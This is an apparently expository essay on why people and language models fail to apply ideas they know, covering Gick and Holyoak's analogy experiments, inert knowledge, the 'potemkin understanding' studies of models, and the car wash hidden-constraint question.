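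Eleven of the twelve students who got a hint solved the problem. Of the fifteen who got no hint, three solved it, but two of those three gave only partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. So perhaps only one student in fifteen made the connection without a hint, within half an hour of writing out the general's solution from memory.

The irrelevant stories may have made the connection harder to see. In the last experiment, 37 students memorized only the general's story, some before they saw the doctor's problem and some after working on it for ten minutes. Sixteen solved the problem before the hint (including two who solved it before reading the story), twelve more solved it after the hint, and nine never solved it. Students who had worked on the problem before reading the story were no more likely to see the connection than those who read the story first.

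Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, summarize this research as showing that about 10% of people find the converging rays without the story, about 30% with the story, and about 75% after a hint. In the two original experiments, 20% and 43% of people found them with the story but no hint, and the groups were small enough that this difference could easily be chance.

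A later replication, reported in Bauernschmidt's Purdue University thesis *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, found even less unprompted use. Students without a hint did no better than students who had never read the story, while those who got the hint did significantly better than both groups.

### What a hint can show

Using the general's story to solve the doctor's problem takes three steps. A student must first recall the story and notice that it is relevant. The student must then map one problem onto the other, matching the fortress to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the small groups of soldiers to weak rays. Finally, the student must adapt the general's plan, because soldiers can walk down different roads, but the doctor may need several ray machines.

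Novick and Holyoak (1991) treat mapping and adapting as separate steps, and one of Gick and Holyoak's students completed only the first. She had read a version of the story in which the general finds a single road without mines. She matched the fortress to the tumour and realized that she needed one safe route through the body, but unlike other students, who suggested the oesophagus, she couldn't think of one.

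Students who get the hint learn that a story may be useful but not how, so they still have to map it onto the problem and adapt it themselves. If someone fails without the hint and succeeds with it, they most likely hadn't noticed the connection. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) rely on this reasoning in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* when they compare solutions before and after a hint.

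Gick and Holyoak's data suggest that the students without a hint had not forgotten the story. They remembered on average 33.5 of the 43 statements into which the researchers divided it, slightly more than the students with the hint, and every student in both groups remembered the roads arranged like spokes. The data also count against the idea that people solve the problem after a hint only because they have had longer to think. Ten students went through the same stages with the story about the twins instead of the general's. One solved the problem at the first attempt, and extra time helped none of the others.

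The method yields three quantities. Let *B* be the share of people who solve the problem without the story, *U* the share who solve it with the story but no hint, and *H* the share who have solved it by the end, after a hint. Then:

- *U* − *B* estimates how often people used the story unprompted.
- *H* − *U* estimates how many more could have used it if they had noticed that it was relevant.
- 1 − *H* is the share who fail even with the hint.

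With the round figures above, these come to 20, 45 and 25 percentage points. In Bauernschmidt's replication, *U* − *B* was close to zero.

*H* − *U* somewhat overstates the role of noticing. A student who knows that one of three stories will help can try each in turn, but nobody can do that with everything they have learned. Gick and Holyoak also suggest that students concentrate on a story's exact wording while memorizing it, and that the hint may lead them to look for a general principle in it.

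Some students still fail after the hint because it is difficult to match the story to the problem. In one variant of the story, the general has to stage a parade that the whole country can see, and he again sends small groups down all the roads. His solution is almost word for word the same, but his problem is less like the doctor's. Of the students given this story, 49% found the converging-rays solution, compared with 76% of those given the attack story, although both groups knew that the story might help.

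### What makes people notice

People are much more likely to recall a useful example if it looks like the problem in front of them. Holyoak and Koh showed this with a story about an expensive lightbulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass, so the solution is to aim several weak lasers at the filament from different sides.

Other versions used ultrasound instead of lasers. Lasers are more like the doctor's rays, but the logic of the solution is the same with either. Some versions changed the reason for using several machines, so that the glass was in no danger but no single machine was strong enough. Students read one version, worked on unrelated reasoning problems, and then tried the doctor's problem.

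| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved before the hint | Solved by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Lasers, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Changing lasers to ultrasound cut the average success rate before the hint from 51% to 26%. After the hint, the rates were 68% and 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surface resemblance therefore affected whether people thought of the story, but not whether they could use it. Changing the logic reduced success both before and after the hint. The effect of surface resemblance helps explain why sunk costs are hard to spot, since a half-built canal and a dull film pose the same problem but don't look alike.

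In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) tried adding a statement of the general principle to a single story, with no notable success. Asking students to summarize the story didn't help much either. Students did better after reading two stories with the same solution, such as the general's and one about a fire chief who has a ring of people throw buckets of water at a blaze all at once. By describing how the stories were alike, students could form a schema, a general description of a type of problem and its solution. The better their descriptions captured the idea of converging forces, the more often they solved the doctor's problem, even before the hint.

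Catrambone and Holyoak separated the effect of comparing two stories from that of just reading them. Of the students who read both stories and wrote about their similarities, 47% solved the doctor's problem before the hint. Only 16% of those who read both without comparing them did, not reliably more than the roughly 10% who solve it with no story. After the hint, the totals were 74% for students who hadn't compared the stories and 68% for those who had. Both groups could use the idea about equally well, so comparing the stories had mainly made it easier to think of. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) call comparison during learning the best-established way to promote this kind of transfer.

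The benefit of comparing the stories disappeared when the setting changed. In Catrambone and Holyoak's second experiment, students read two stories, then either spent half an hour on a questionnaire for a different study or came back a week later to a different room. Between 6% and 11% solved the doctor's problem before the hint, whether or not they had compared the stories. After the hint, the total who had solved it ranged from 38% to 71%. The students who waited a week did worse, probably because some had forgotten the stories. But after half an hour, most could still use a story once someone reminded them of it.

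Catrambone and Holyoak restored some unprompted transfer even after a week's delay and a change of setting. They gave students three stories instead of two, asked detailed questions that directed them to the important parts of each, and reworded the doctor's problem slightly to emphasize what it shared with the stories. The rewording is itself a hint, though a weaker one than telling people to use what they have read.

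Bauernschmidt's thesis compares noticing an analogy to prospective memory, which is remembering to do something one has planned, such as posting a letter on the way to work. People can forget to post the letter even though they know how to post one. In the thesis's second experiment, students received one of three versions of an instruction to remember the relevant features of a problem. Results did not differ significantly between the versions, but students who received any of them did better than the students in the first experiment who had no hint.

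### Inert knowledge and production deficiency

Teachers noticed this problem long before psychologists measured it. In *The Aims of Education*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained that schools fill pupils with "inert ideas", which they take in without using, testing or combining them. The term "inert knowledge" comes from this complaint.

Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who studied how children write, took up the idea in the 1980s. A child who stops after a few lines often writes a good deal more if an adult asks for more. The adult supplies no facts, so the child must have already known what they added.

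In their 1996 review *Inert Knowledge*, Alexander Renkl, Heinz Mandl and Hans Gruber sorted the proposed explanations into three groups. On one view, people have usable knowledge but fail to use it, perhaps because they don't monitor their own thinking or don't think the effort is worthwhile. On another, the knowledge itself is defective, for example because someone has learned a rule but not when it applies. The most radical view is that knowledge is always partly tied to the situation in which a person learned it, so teachers shouldn't expect it to carry over unchanged to other situations.

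The hint experiments fit the first view best, because students who could solve the problem after a one-sentence hint must already have had most of what they needed. The second view also explains part of the results, since students who compared two stories learned something about when the solution applies.

A 1966 study found a similar pattern in young children. John Flavell and two colleagues showed children a row of pictures and asked them to remember the order in which the experimenter pointed to some of them. During the wait afterward, an observer who could lip-read watched for children repeating the pictures' names to themselves. Only 2 of 20 five-year-olds did so, compared with 12 of 20 seven-year-olds and 17 of 20 ten-year-olds.

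In a follow-up experiment with six- and seven-year-olds, Flavell's group asked the children who hadn't rehearsed the names to whisper them. They did so easily, and then remembered about as well as the children who had rehearsed unprompted. Flavell called this a production deficiency, meaning that a child can use a strategy and benefits from it, but doesn't start using it without being told. When the experimenters later let the children choose whether to rehearse, more than half of those who had needed the instruction stopped, and their memory got worse again.

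By then the children knew the strategy and had just used it on the same task, so they almost certainly saw that it applied. They may not have realized how much it helped, or may have found it too much trouble. A reminder can get someone to use an idea once without making them inclined to use it again.

### Ability, inclination and sensitivity

David Perkins, Eileen Jay and Shari Tishman give a general account of such failures in *Beyond Abilities* (1993). They argue that good thinking depends on ability, inclination and sensitivity (their word for noticing). Intelligence tests mostly measure ability, because people taking them know from each question that there is something to work out and have a reason to try.

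To separate the three, Perkins, Tishman and other colleagues wrote short stories in which the characters think badly. A character might treat a decision as a choice between two options when there are others, or consider only one side of a question. The researchers then prompted students in stages:

1. The students read a story and underlined any passage where they saw a problem with the thinking, adding a note to explain it. Success at this stage takes all three components.
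2. The researchers pointed out the passages that a student had missed and asked whether anything was wrong there. The student no longer had to find the passage, but still had to care enough about the flaw to object to it.
3. The researchers asked directly for the missing thinking, for example a list of other options. Someone who failed even now probably lacked the ability.

The shortfall came mostly from not noticing flaws, and less from a lack of inclination or ability. Students missed most of the flaws when reading the stories on their own, but many could correct a flaw when somebody pointed to it, and more could when asked for exactly the thinking that was missing. The experiment may even underestimate how hard noticing is, because the students knew from the start to look for bad thinking, while someone polishing a colleague's budget memo has no such instruction.

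Keith Stanovich and Richard West found a related pattern in reasoning errors. In a 2008 paper, they compared university students with higher and lower scores on the SAT, an American college admission test. The students with higher scores were no less prone to many well-known biases, including the sunk cost effect. They did better on some other problems, such as judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with their beliefs.

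Stanovich and West explain the difference by what avoiding each error requires. A person must know the relevant rule, detect that their first answer needs correcting, and then carry out the correction. Cognitive ability helps most with the last step. In a typical sunk cost experiment, each participant sees only one version of a story, and nothing in it suggests that their first answer might be wrong, so a clever person who doesn't suspect an error has no reason to think harder than anyone else.

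Whether people use what they know can depend heavily on whether they notice that it's needed. About 70% of university students accept as valid the argument that roses are living things because all living things need water and roses need water. The argument is invalid because the premises don't rule out that something lifeless also needs water. Far fewer students would accept an argument of the same form, that mice are insects because all insects need oxygen and mice need oxygen. The absurd conclusion about mice alerts people to the flaw, which is easier to miss when the conclusion is true.

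Instructions can also act as hints. When an experimenter tells people to set their own opinions aside and judge only the quality of an argument, those with higher cognitive ability show less bias in favour of their own side, but without that instruction, ability makes little difference. Part of what looks like poor reasoning therefore happens because people don't notice that the situation calls for reasoning.

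### Does the laboratory understate everyday transfer?

Some psychologists object that these experiments make people look worse at transfer than they are. A student who reads one story about a general for what seems to be a memory study has little reason to think about military strategy again. In daily life, people draw on subjects they know well and problems they care about.

Kevin Dunbar recorded the meetings of molecular biology laboratories in the 1990s and found that the scientists used 3 to 15 analogies in a meeting without being told to. With Isabelle Blanchette, he also asked people to produce analogies for a political issue. Most chose examples from quite different subjects that shared the issue's structure. So people can see deep similarities when they make the comparison themselves, though they often miss them when an experimenter chooses the example.

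Stories that people have known since childhood can also help them solve problems years later. Zhe Chen and two colleagues gave American and Chinese students problems that resembled folk tales from one country or the other. The Americans were much better at finding the way out of a cave by leaving a trail, as in *Hansel and Gretel*. The Chinese students were much better at a weighing problem that resembled a Chinese tale about weighing an elephant using a boat.

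Holyoak and Koh found that most students who had studied a solution in their textbook applied it to a new problem without a hint. They tested 21 psychology students whose course had covered the doctor's problem three to seven days earlier, and 10 whose course used other textbooks. They asked both groups how to mend the lightbulb, without mentioning the course. Of the students who had studied the doctor's problem, 81% suggested using lasers from several directions, compared with 10% of the others. Three of the four in the first group who failed couldn't solve the doctor's problem either, so they may never have learned its solution.

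This is good evidence that people's rates of transfer are not always low. But lasers look a lot like X-rays, and most of the analogies in Dunbar's laboratories were also close ones, between one biological system and another. His recordings also capture only the analogies that scientists made, so unlike the experiments, they can't show when people missed a useful one.

Laboratory experiments can also overstate transfer. A student who reads a story and is given a puzzle right afterwards may suspect that the two are connected. Holyoak and Koh point out that this could account for all of the roughly 20% who seemed to use the general's story spontaneously, and the drop after a change of setting is consistent with that explanation. The safest conclusion is that people often transfer ideas between things that look alike or that they know well, but seldom apply an idea they have met only once to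 something that looks different.

### Comparing a person's gap with a machine's

The students who memorized the general's story had just written down his solution, and most could apply it after a hint. They hadn't used it before the hint, but few people would conclude that they hadn't understood the story. A language model that explains an idea correctly and then fails to use it unprompted may also understand it. The failure alone doesn't show whether the model understands the idea, or whether it fails for the same reason as a person.

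A fair comparison between people and language models has to match their exposure to the idea. The students had seen the general's plan once, whereas a concept like the sunk cost fallacy usually appears many times in a model's training data. People who have studied the subject are a better comparison, such as the 61 economics students who did no better than psychology students on the ski trip problem. If researchers compared a model only with novices, they might excuse failures that would be surprising in an expert.

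Researchers can learn more from the pattern of a model's failures than from their number. If a hint as bare as Gick and Holyoak's helps a model almost as much as naming the concept does, the main obstacle was probably noticing that the concept applied. If the model still fails when the prompt names the concept and supplies the relevant facts, it has trouble applying the concept. Researchers can also change the surface of a problem and keep its logic, as Holyoak and Koh did with ultrasound. A model that fails on the new version even after a hint differs from their students, who overcame their difficulty with it once they had the hint.

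Gick and Holyoak could measure *B*, the success rate without the story, by testing people who hadn't read it. Researchers often have no comparable baseline for a language model, because its developers can't easily remove a well-known concept from its training. The doctor's problem itself is now a poor test of transfer for language models, because the solution has been in psychology textbooks for decades and a model may simply reproduce it from training. However, researchers can give the same model a problem with and without a hint many times, starting afresh each time, which they can't do with a person who has already had the hint.

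## Whether models can use the concepts they define

Most of the students who had read about the general could use his plan once they got a hint. Before researchers can say the same of a language model, they have to check that it can use a concept when the request names it. They usually ask the model to define the concept (level 1) and then give it tasks that mention the concept (level 2). In the best-known experiment of this kind, models from 2024 and early 2025 defined almost every concept correctly but got between a quarter and two-fifths of the tasks wrong.

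### What a correct definition proves

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) begins with ordinary exams. Teachers can trust an exam that contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will give the wrong definition and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

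Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and possible haikus. An interpretation is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1}, where 1 means the string is valid under that interpretation and 0 means it is not. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have, and every member except *f*\* is a way of misunderstanding the concept.

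Suppose people have only two interpretations of "haiku", the correct one and one with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables. The last column of this table adds an interpretation that no person has but a model might.

| Text | Correct (*f*\*) | 5-8-5 mistake | A possible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables." | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | 1 | 0 | 1 |
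| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A teacher needs only one question to tell which of the two human interpretations a student has. If the student accepts the definition in the top row, she must have the correct interpretation, and the teacher can predict her answers about every poem. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term keystone for a minimal set of questions that identifies the correct interpretation. Formally, a keystone *S* is a minimal set of strings such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\* itself.

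The model in the last column also accepts the definition, but it accepts the 5-8-5 poem too. It has what the paper calls potemkin understanding, which means that *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*. Each string it gets wrong, here the 5-8-5 poem, is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate façades with nothing behind them.

Now let *F*ₗ be the set of interpretations that language models can have. If *F*ₗ is a subset of *F*ₕ, an exam that is a valid test of understanding for people is also valid for models. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people can't, a model may pass the exam without understanding it. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on others from the same exam. But a teacher also expects a student with that score to be able to use the concept elsewhere, and the score doesn't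 justify expecting this of a model.

The framework doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstandings. It treats an interpretation of a concept as a function that gives one answer for each string, so someone who understands haikus but miscounts the syllables in one poem has, strictly speaking, an incorrect interpretation. Since people make such mistakes, a few errors by a model prove little. Judging its understanding requires looking at how many errors it makes and how they compare with a person's.

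### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, including the sunk cost fallacy. The models were Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among them. Their developers have since replaced all seven. The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the models' 224 definitions were correct.

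A model that defined a concept correctly then did three kinds of task, all of which named the concept. In classification, it had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme or whether the writer of a Reddit post was catastrophizing. In generation, it had to produce an instance that met extra conditions. In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by completing a partial haiku.

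GPT-4o, for example, clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then produced words that didn't rhyme where they should have. When the researchers asked about those words, it seemed to recognize that they didn't rhyme.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Best and worst models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | about 27% | DeepSeek-R1 (23%), Qwen2-VL (33%) |
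| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 (23%), Qwen2-VL (62%) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | Claude 3.5 (29%), DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL (52%) |

The potemkin rate is the share of answers that models get wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues double this share. A model that guesses gets half of yes-or-no questions wrong, so after doubling, guessing scores 1 and perfect performance scores 0.

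Some adjustment for guessing is reasonable, because an error rate of 27% is poor on questions where a coin toss would get 50% wrong. But some readers object that this adjustment inflates the numbers, and it does make classification look like the hardest task, even though models made the fewest errors on it.

One critic halved the rates for classification, generation and editing, which brings the last two down to 20%. This is a mistake, because the captions of the published tables mention scaling only for classification. The figures are consistent with the captions. GPT-4o's rate for generating game theory examples was 0.78, or seven failures in nine attempts. If that rate had been doubled, the actual number of failures would be three and a half, which is impossible.

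### Would people have done better?

A correct definition may not be enough to show that even a person understands a concept, because students can memorize one for an exam. If many of those students can't use the concept, a model that can define it but can't use it is failing in a way that people also do.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They concede that a teacher might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until she has applied it a few times. So they simulated longer keystones, which combined the definition with several correct classifications, and checked whether models that passed them also got ten further classifications right. The longer keystones improved the results only modestly. But if the standard was ten out of ten, it was severe, because a model that gets each question right 90% of the time would meet it only about 35% of the time.

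A more serious weakness is the lack of a human baseline. The lay summary of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* describes the tasks as ones that "any human with true conceptual understanding would handle easily". The paper supports this with selected examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make. Selected examples can show that some of the errors are strange, but not how many.

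Some of the tasks would have been hard for people too. The researchers picked conditions for the literary tasks at random from three lists, so a prompt could be to write a Shakespearean sonnet about gratitude that uses no adjectives and contains the word "nectar". Few people who can define a sonnet could write that one on their first attempt.

In some game theory tasks, the models had to construct a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose an action with a particular probability. This requires adjusting the *other* player's payoffs until that other player has no reason to prefer either action, which is easy to get wrong even with the definition at hand. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task but correctly classified 82% and 73% of the game theory examples. They may have understood the concepts fairly well but been unable to construct the games.

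The labels for psychological biases are also open to doubt. Three psychologists read each of 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the majority vote counted as the correct answer. In one post, a 19-year-old is worried because his girlfriend guards her phone. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the tendency to assume that other people have selfish motives, and reasonable experts could disagree about that.

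The models went against the majority vote in 31% to 41% of these cases. Psychologists rejected a smaller share of the examples of biases that the models wrote themselves, from none of Claude 3.5's to 27% of Qwen2-VL's. Some of the classification errors probably come from the posts, because real posts are often borderline, while a model can choose a clear case when it makes up an example. Borderline cases can't explain the game theory results, because economics PhD students had constructed those examples to be true or false, and models still misclassified between 9% and 27% of them.

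The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models often misused concepts they had just defined, but much weaker evidence that they did so in ways no person would.

### Asking models to check their own work

One way to avoid disputes about labels is to compare a model's answers with each other. Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five true and five false instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each one was an instance of the concept. On average, the models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, which was doubled to give an incoherence score of 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so 2% of the time or less.

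This kind of error differs from the 5-8-5 mistake. The person who miscounts haikus consistently applies one wrong interpretation, but a model that writes a slant rhyme and then denies that it is one has no single interpretation. A model can also be consistently wrong, so a low incoherence score doesn't prove that it understands the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues then extended the method to topics for which they had no labels. They started with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, that a model had answered correctly. The procedure had three steps:

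1. The model wrote five more questions about the same concept.
2. It answered each question, and also wrote a version of the answer with a subtle error in it.
3. In a separate query, it graded the answers. It should have accepted the originals and rejected the altered versions.

The grades were wrong in this sense 31% of the time, which the paper again doubles and reports as a potemkin rate of 0.62. The researchers call this a lower bound. A model that rejects its own answer has misapplied the concept in either the answer or the grade, but the procedure misses the error when a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it.

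In one example, a Claude model wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. The grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other person's mother. The model correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but disagreed with that answer when grading it.

The figure is a lower bound only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model might instead have written an ambiguous question, or altered an answer in a way that left it correct. The grading instructions also required the model to reject any answer whose reasoning was not completely correct. This may be why o3-mini, which almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, had an error rate of 33% here.

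Earlier that year, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025), in *Explain-Query-Test*, had models explain a concept, write multiple-choice questions based on the explanation, and later answer them without seeing the explanation. The models did worse on these questions than on the benchmark the topics came from. But each model had also written the answer key, so a low score could mean that it was bad at writing questions.

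No published study seems to have rerun the 32-concept test on models from 2026. The closest is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), by one of the test's authors and a new colleague. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts from general, medical, financial and other professional benchmarks. They too had each model produce something and then judge it, and they scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

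The older incoherence score of 0.22 corresponds to 0.78 on this scale. In the new study, models averaged 0.89 when they had written a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when they had written an invalid one. This is no clear improvement, but the concepts were different and may have been harder. GPT-5.2, the newest model, was less consistent than GPT-5 on these two tests, scoring 0.86 and 0.69 compared with 0.96 and 0.91. In another test, GPT-5.2 rewrote multiple-choice questions so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then did little better than chance at choosing it.

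Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified. With only ten models, the cause could be some other difference between them, such as a general tendency to approve whatever they check. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict how often the model made mistakes involving that concept. Agreement between a model's answer and its own review doesn't prove that the answer is right.

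The gap between two uses of the same knowledge can also depend heavily on the test conditions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge possible answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one type of problem. GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing, and Opus scored 0.08 lower. Under different conditions, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, and the gap between its two scores shrank to 0.008.

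### Familiar physics in an unfamiliar form

A model may have been trained on so much text about a textbook concept that it can answer most questions about the concept without much understanding. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, tried to rule this out by drawing physical concepts on grids of coloured squares. Their benchmark, PhysiCo, covers 52 concepts such as gravity, inertia and the reflection of light. Each question shows three pairs of grids, before and after some change. For gravity, the change might be an apple falling from a tree. The model chooses from four options, so the name of the correct concept is always in the prompt.

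The models did well when tested on these concepts in words. GPT-4 identified 95% of them from a Wikipedia definition with the name blanked out, and human raters found no factual errors in the descriptions it wrote. On grids that the researchers designed for the benchmark, people answered 89.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 45.2% for GPT-4o and 42.5% for o1, an early reasoning model. Guessing would give 25%.

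Yu and colleagues also took grids from an existing set of abstract puzzles and labelled them with the concepts they brought to mind. These labels were more subjective, and people's accuracy fell to 77.8%. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest among the models, with 55% compared with 29.5% on the purpose-made grids. It tended to work out an exact rule for turning one grid into the other, which suits the puzzles but not the looser physical pictures in the purpose-made grids.

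The people taking the test could ask GPT-4o to define any concept they found unclear, so a person could apply GPT-4o's explanation to a picture that GPT-4o itself got wrong. When the researchers had GPT-4o describe each of the four concepts before choosing, its score on the purpose-made test questions fell from 45.2% to 43.5%.

To check whether language models were failing simply because they are bad at reading grids, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and what had changed. It was right 86.7% of the time. Showing GPT-4 worked examples with other concepts didn't help, and training two small open models on grid puzzles made no significant difference.

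These checks make the objection less likely to be right but don't rule it out. A model might see that a red square has moved down three rows but have little practice in treating such squares as falling objects, whereas people have been reading diagrams since childhood. Also, the two models that received the extra training scored close to chance before it, so their failure to improve is weak evidence about stronger models.

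Newer models still have trouble when physics problems differ from what they have read. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave three of them a multi-stage test set in worlds with different physics from ours. Claude Opus 4.7 passed in three of five trials, GPT-5.5 in two and Gemini 3.1 Pro in one. Gemini usually failed at the first stage, which the other two always passed. Five trials each are too few to rank the models, but they failed at different stages, which suggests that they don't all have the same weakness.

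### Is the gap built into language models?

Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that models fail to follow methods they can explain because of how they work and how developers train them. In the main example, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly and used the same two numbers as its worked example, this time with the right result.

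According to Zhang, part of the problem is that a model's representation of a piece of text blends all the contexts in which the text has appeared. The figure 9.11 can also be a date or a software version. When Zhang had LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, complete the phrase "9.11 is a", its continuations included "day" and "tragedy". For "9.9 is a", they included "number" and "decimal". GPT-4o, which also got the comparison wrong, referred to software versions. Version 9.11 does come after version 9.9, so GPT-4o may have applied the correct rule for ordering versions to decimals.

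Zhang next argues that training leads the parts of a model called feed-forward networks to store patterns of questions and answers instead of a general method for calculation. To complete "43 × 78 =", a model first uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from the symbols in the prompt. The feed-forward networks then have to turn this into the answer, 3354. Zhang draws this conclusion because the networks analyzed compute functions made of flat pieces, which can approximate multiplication but never match it exactly.

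Finally, training rewards a model for predicting the next word of an explanation and the next figure of a calculation, but nothing in it makes the explanation guide the calculation. Zhang's evidence comes from giving LLaMA2-7B-chat 250 arithmetic problems, each written as instructions, as an equation and as a short story with the answer. The model's internal representations of the instructions were clearly separate from those of the equations, and those of the stories were closer to the equations.

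This is weak evidence for a disconnect. A sentence of advice and a line of figures are different kinds of text, so a model would probably represent them differently even if it used the advice when calculating. A better test would be to alter the model's representation of the method and see whether its calculations changed.

Zhang's analysis also leaves out models that use tools or write down intermediate steps. A model that must find 23 × 17 in one go may fail, but it can write 23 × 10 = 230 and 23 × 7 = 161, then add them. Zhang accepts that written steps let a model solve more problems but regards them as a workaround for a flaw that remains. People use paper for long multiplication too, and we don't conclude that they don't understand it. The argument is more convincing for models that answer immediately than for reasoning models, although Zhang predicts that the separation between instructions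 and calculations will persist in reasoning models too.

### Knowledge that models use but don't report

A model can also use a concept it can't explain, much as a native speaker says "a big red car" without being able to state the rule. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* measures an "inarticulate gap" by comparing two tests on 121,305 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ by one inflection, such as "many details remain" and "many details remains". In the direct test, a model succeeds if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In the other, it is given both sentences and must reply with the number of the correct one.

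The largest Llama 3 model in the study scored 79% on the direct test but only 57% when asked, where guessing would give 50%. Someone who relied on its answers would think it knew almost no grammar. Gemma 4, a newer model from Google, did better when asked, scoring 82% compared with 76% on the direct test.

However, Gemma 4 had not improved at reporting its knowledge. Before the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, it scored 86% on the direct test and 84% when asked. Both scores fell during that training, and the direct score fell more. A gap between the two scores can therefore close or reverse because the knowledge measured by one test has weakened.

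Neither test requires a model to state a rule of grammar. A model might also do badly when asked because it is poor at following the instruction to reply with only 1 or 2. The pairs cover only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles. Since the researchers switched off reasoning, their results don't show whether a model would report more of its grammatical knowledge if it could think first.

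Even at level 1, giving a definition and checking one are different abilities. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models can tell when a term appears in the wrong context but can't reliably judge definitions of it. They overlook missing parts, and they reject some correct definitions because of connections they made up. A model that passes the definition stage of a potemkin test might still approve a student's faulty definition of the same concept.

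## Whether models apply facts that a question leaves unsaid

Everyday questions often depend on unstated facts. Someone who asks the way to the nearest pharmacy, for example, won't usually add that it has to stock their medicine. A hidden constraint is an unstated fact that determines the right answer, and questions that contain one belong at level 3. These facts are mostly common knowledge, so a model that gets such a question wrong has probably failed to apply a fact it could have stated on request.

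### The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all said walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Some commenters saw it as an example of the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to tell which unstated facts matter to an action.

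People pasted the question into other chatbots and shared screenshots of the answers, most of them wrong. Opper, which gives developers access to many models through one service, notes that users' saved memories and settings may have influenced those answers. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, therefore put the question to 53 models with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning.

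In a single run, 11 of the 53 models answered "drive". Over ten runs each, only five answered "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right. Most of the wrong answers favored walking because it saves fuel and is better for the environment. One wrong answer, from Claude Opus 4.5, was to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it.

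Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments online, put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive, far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. Only seven of the 53 models did better. Some people may have answered without reading the question properly, but that could happen in any quick survey.

Some of the right answers were no better reasoned than the wrong ones. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" on its first run, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them would pollute more than a 50-metre drive. On the next ten runs it gave the same argument but answered "walk".

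### When a right answer proves little

A model might also answer "drive" because it has learned that driving is the safe answer to questions like this. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test for this in *The Model Says Walk* by pairing each question with one without the constraint, such as one about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes account of where the car needs to be should now answer "walk", while one that favours the cautious option will still answer "drive".

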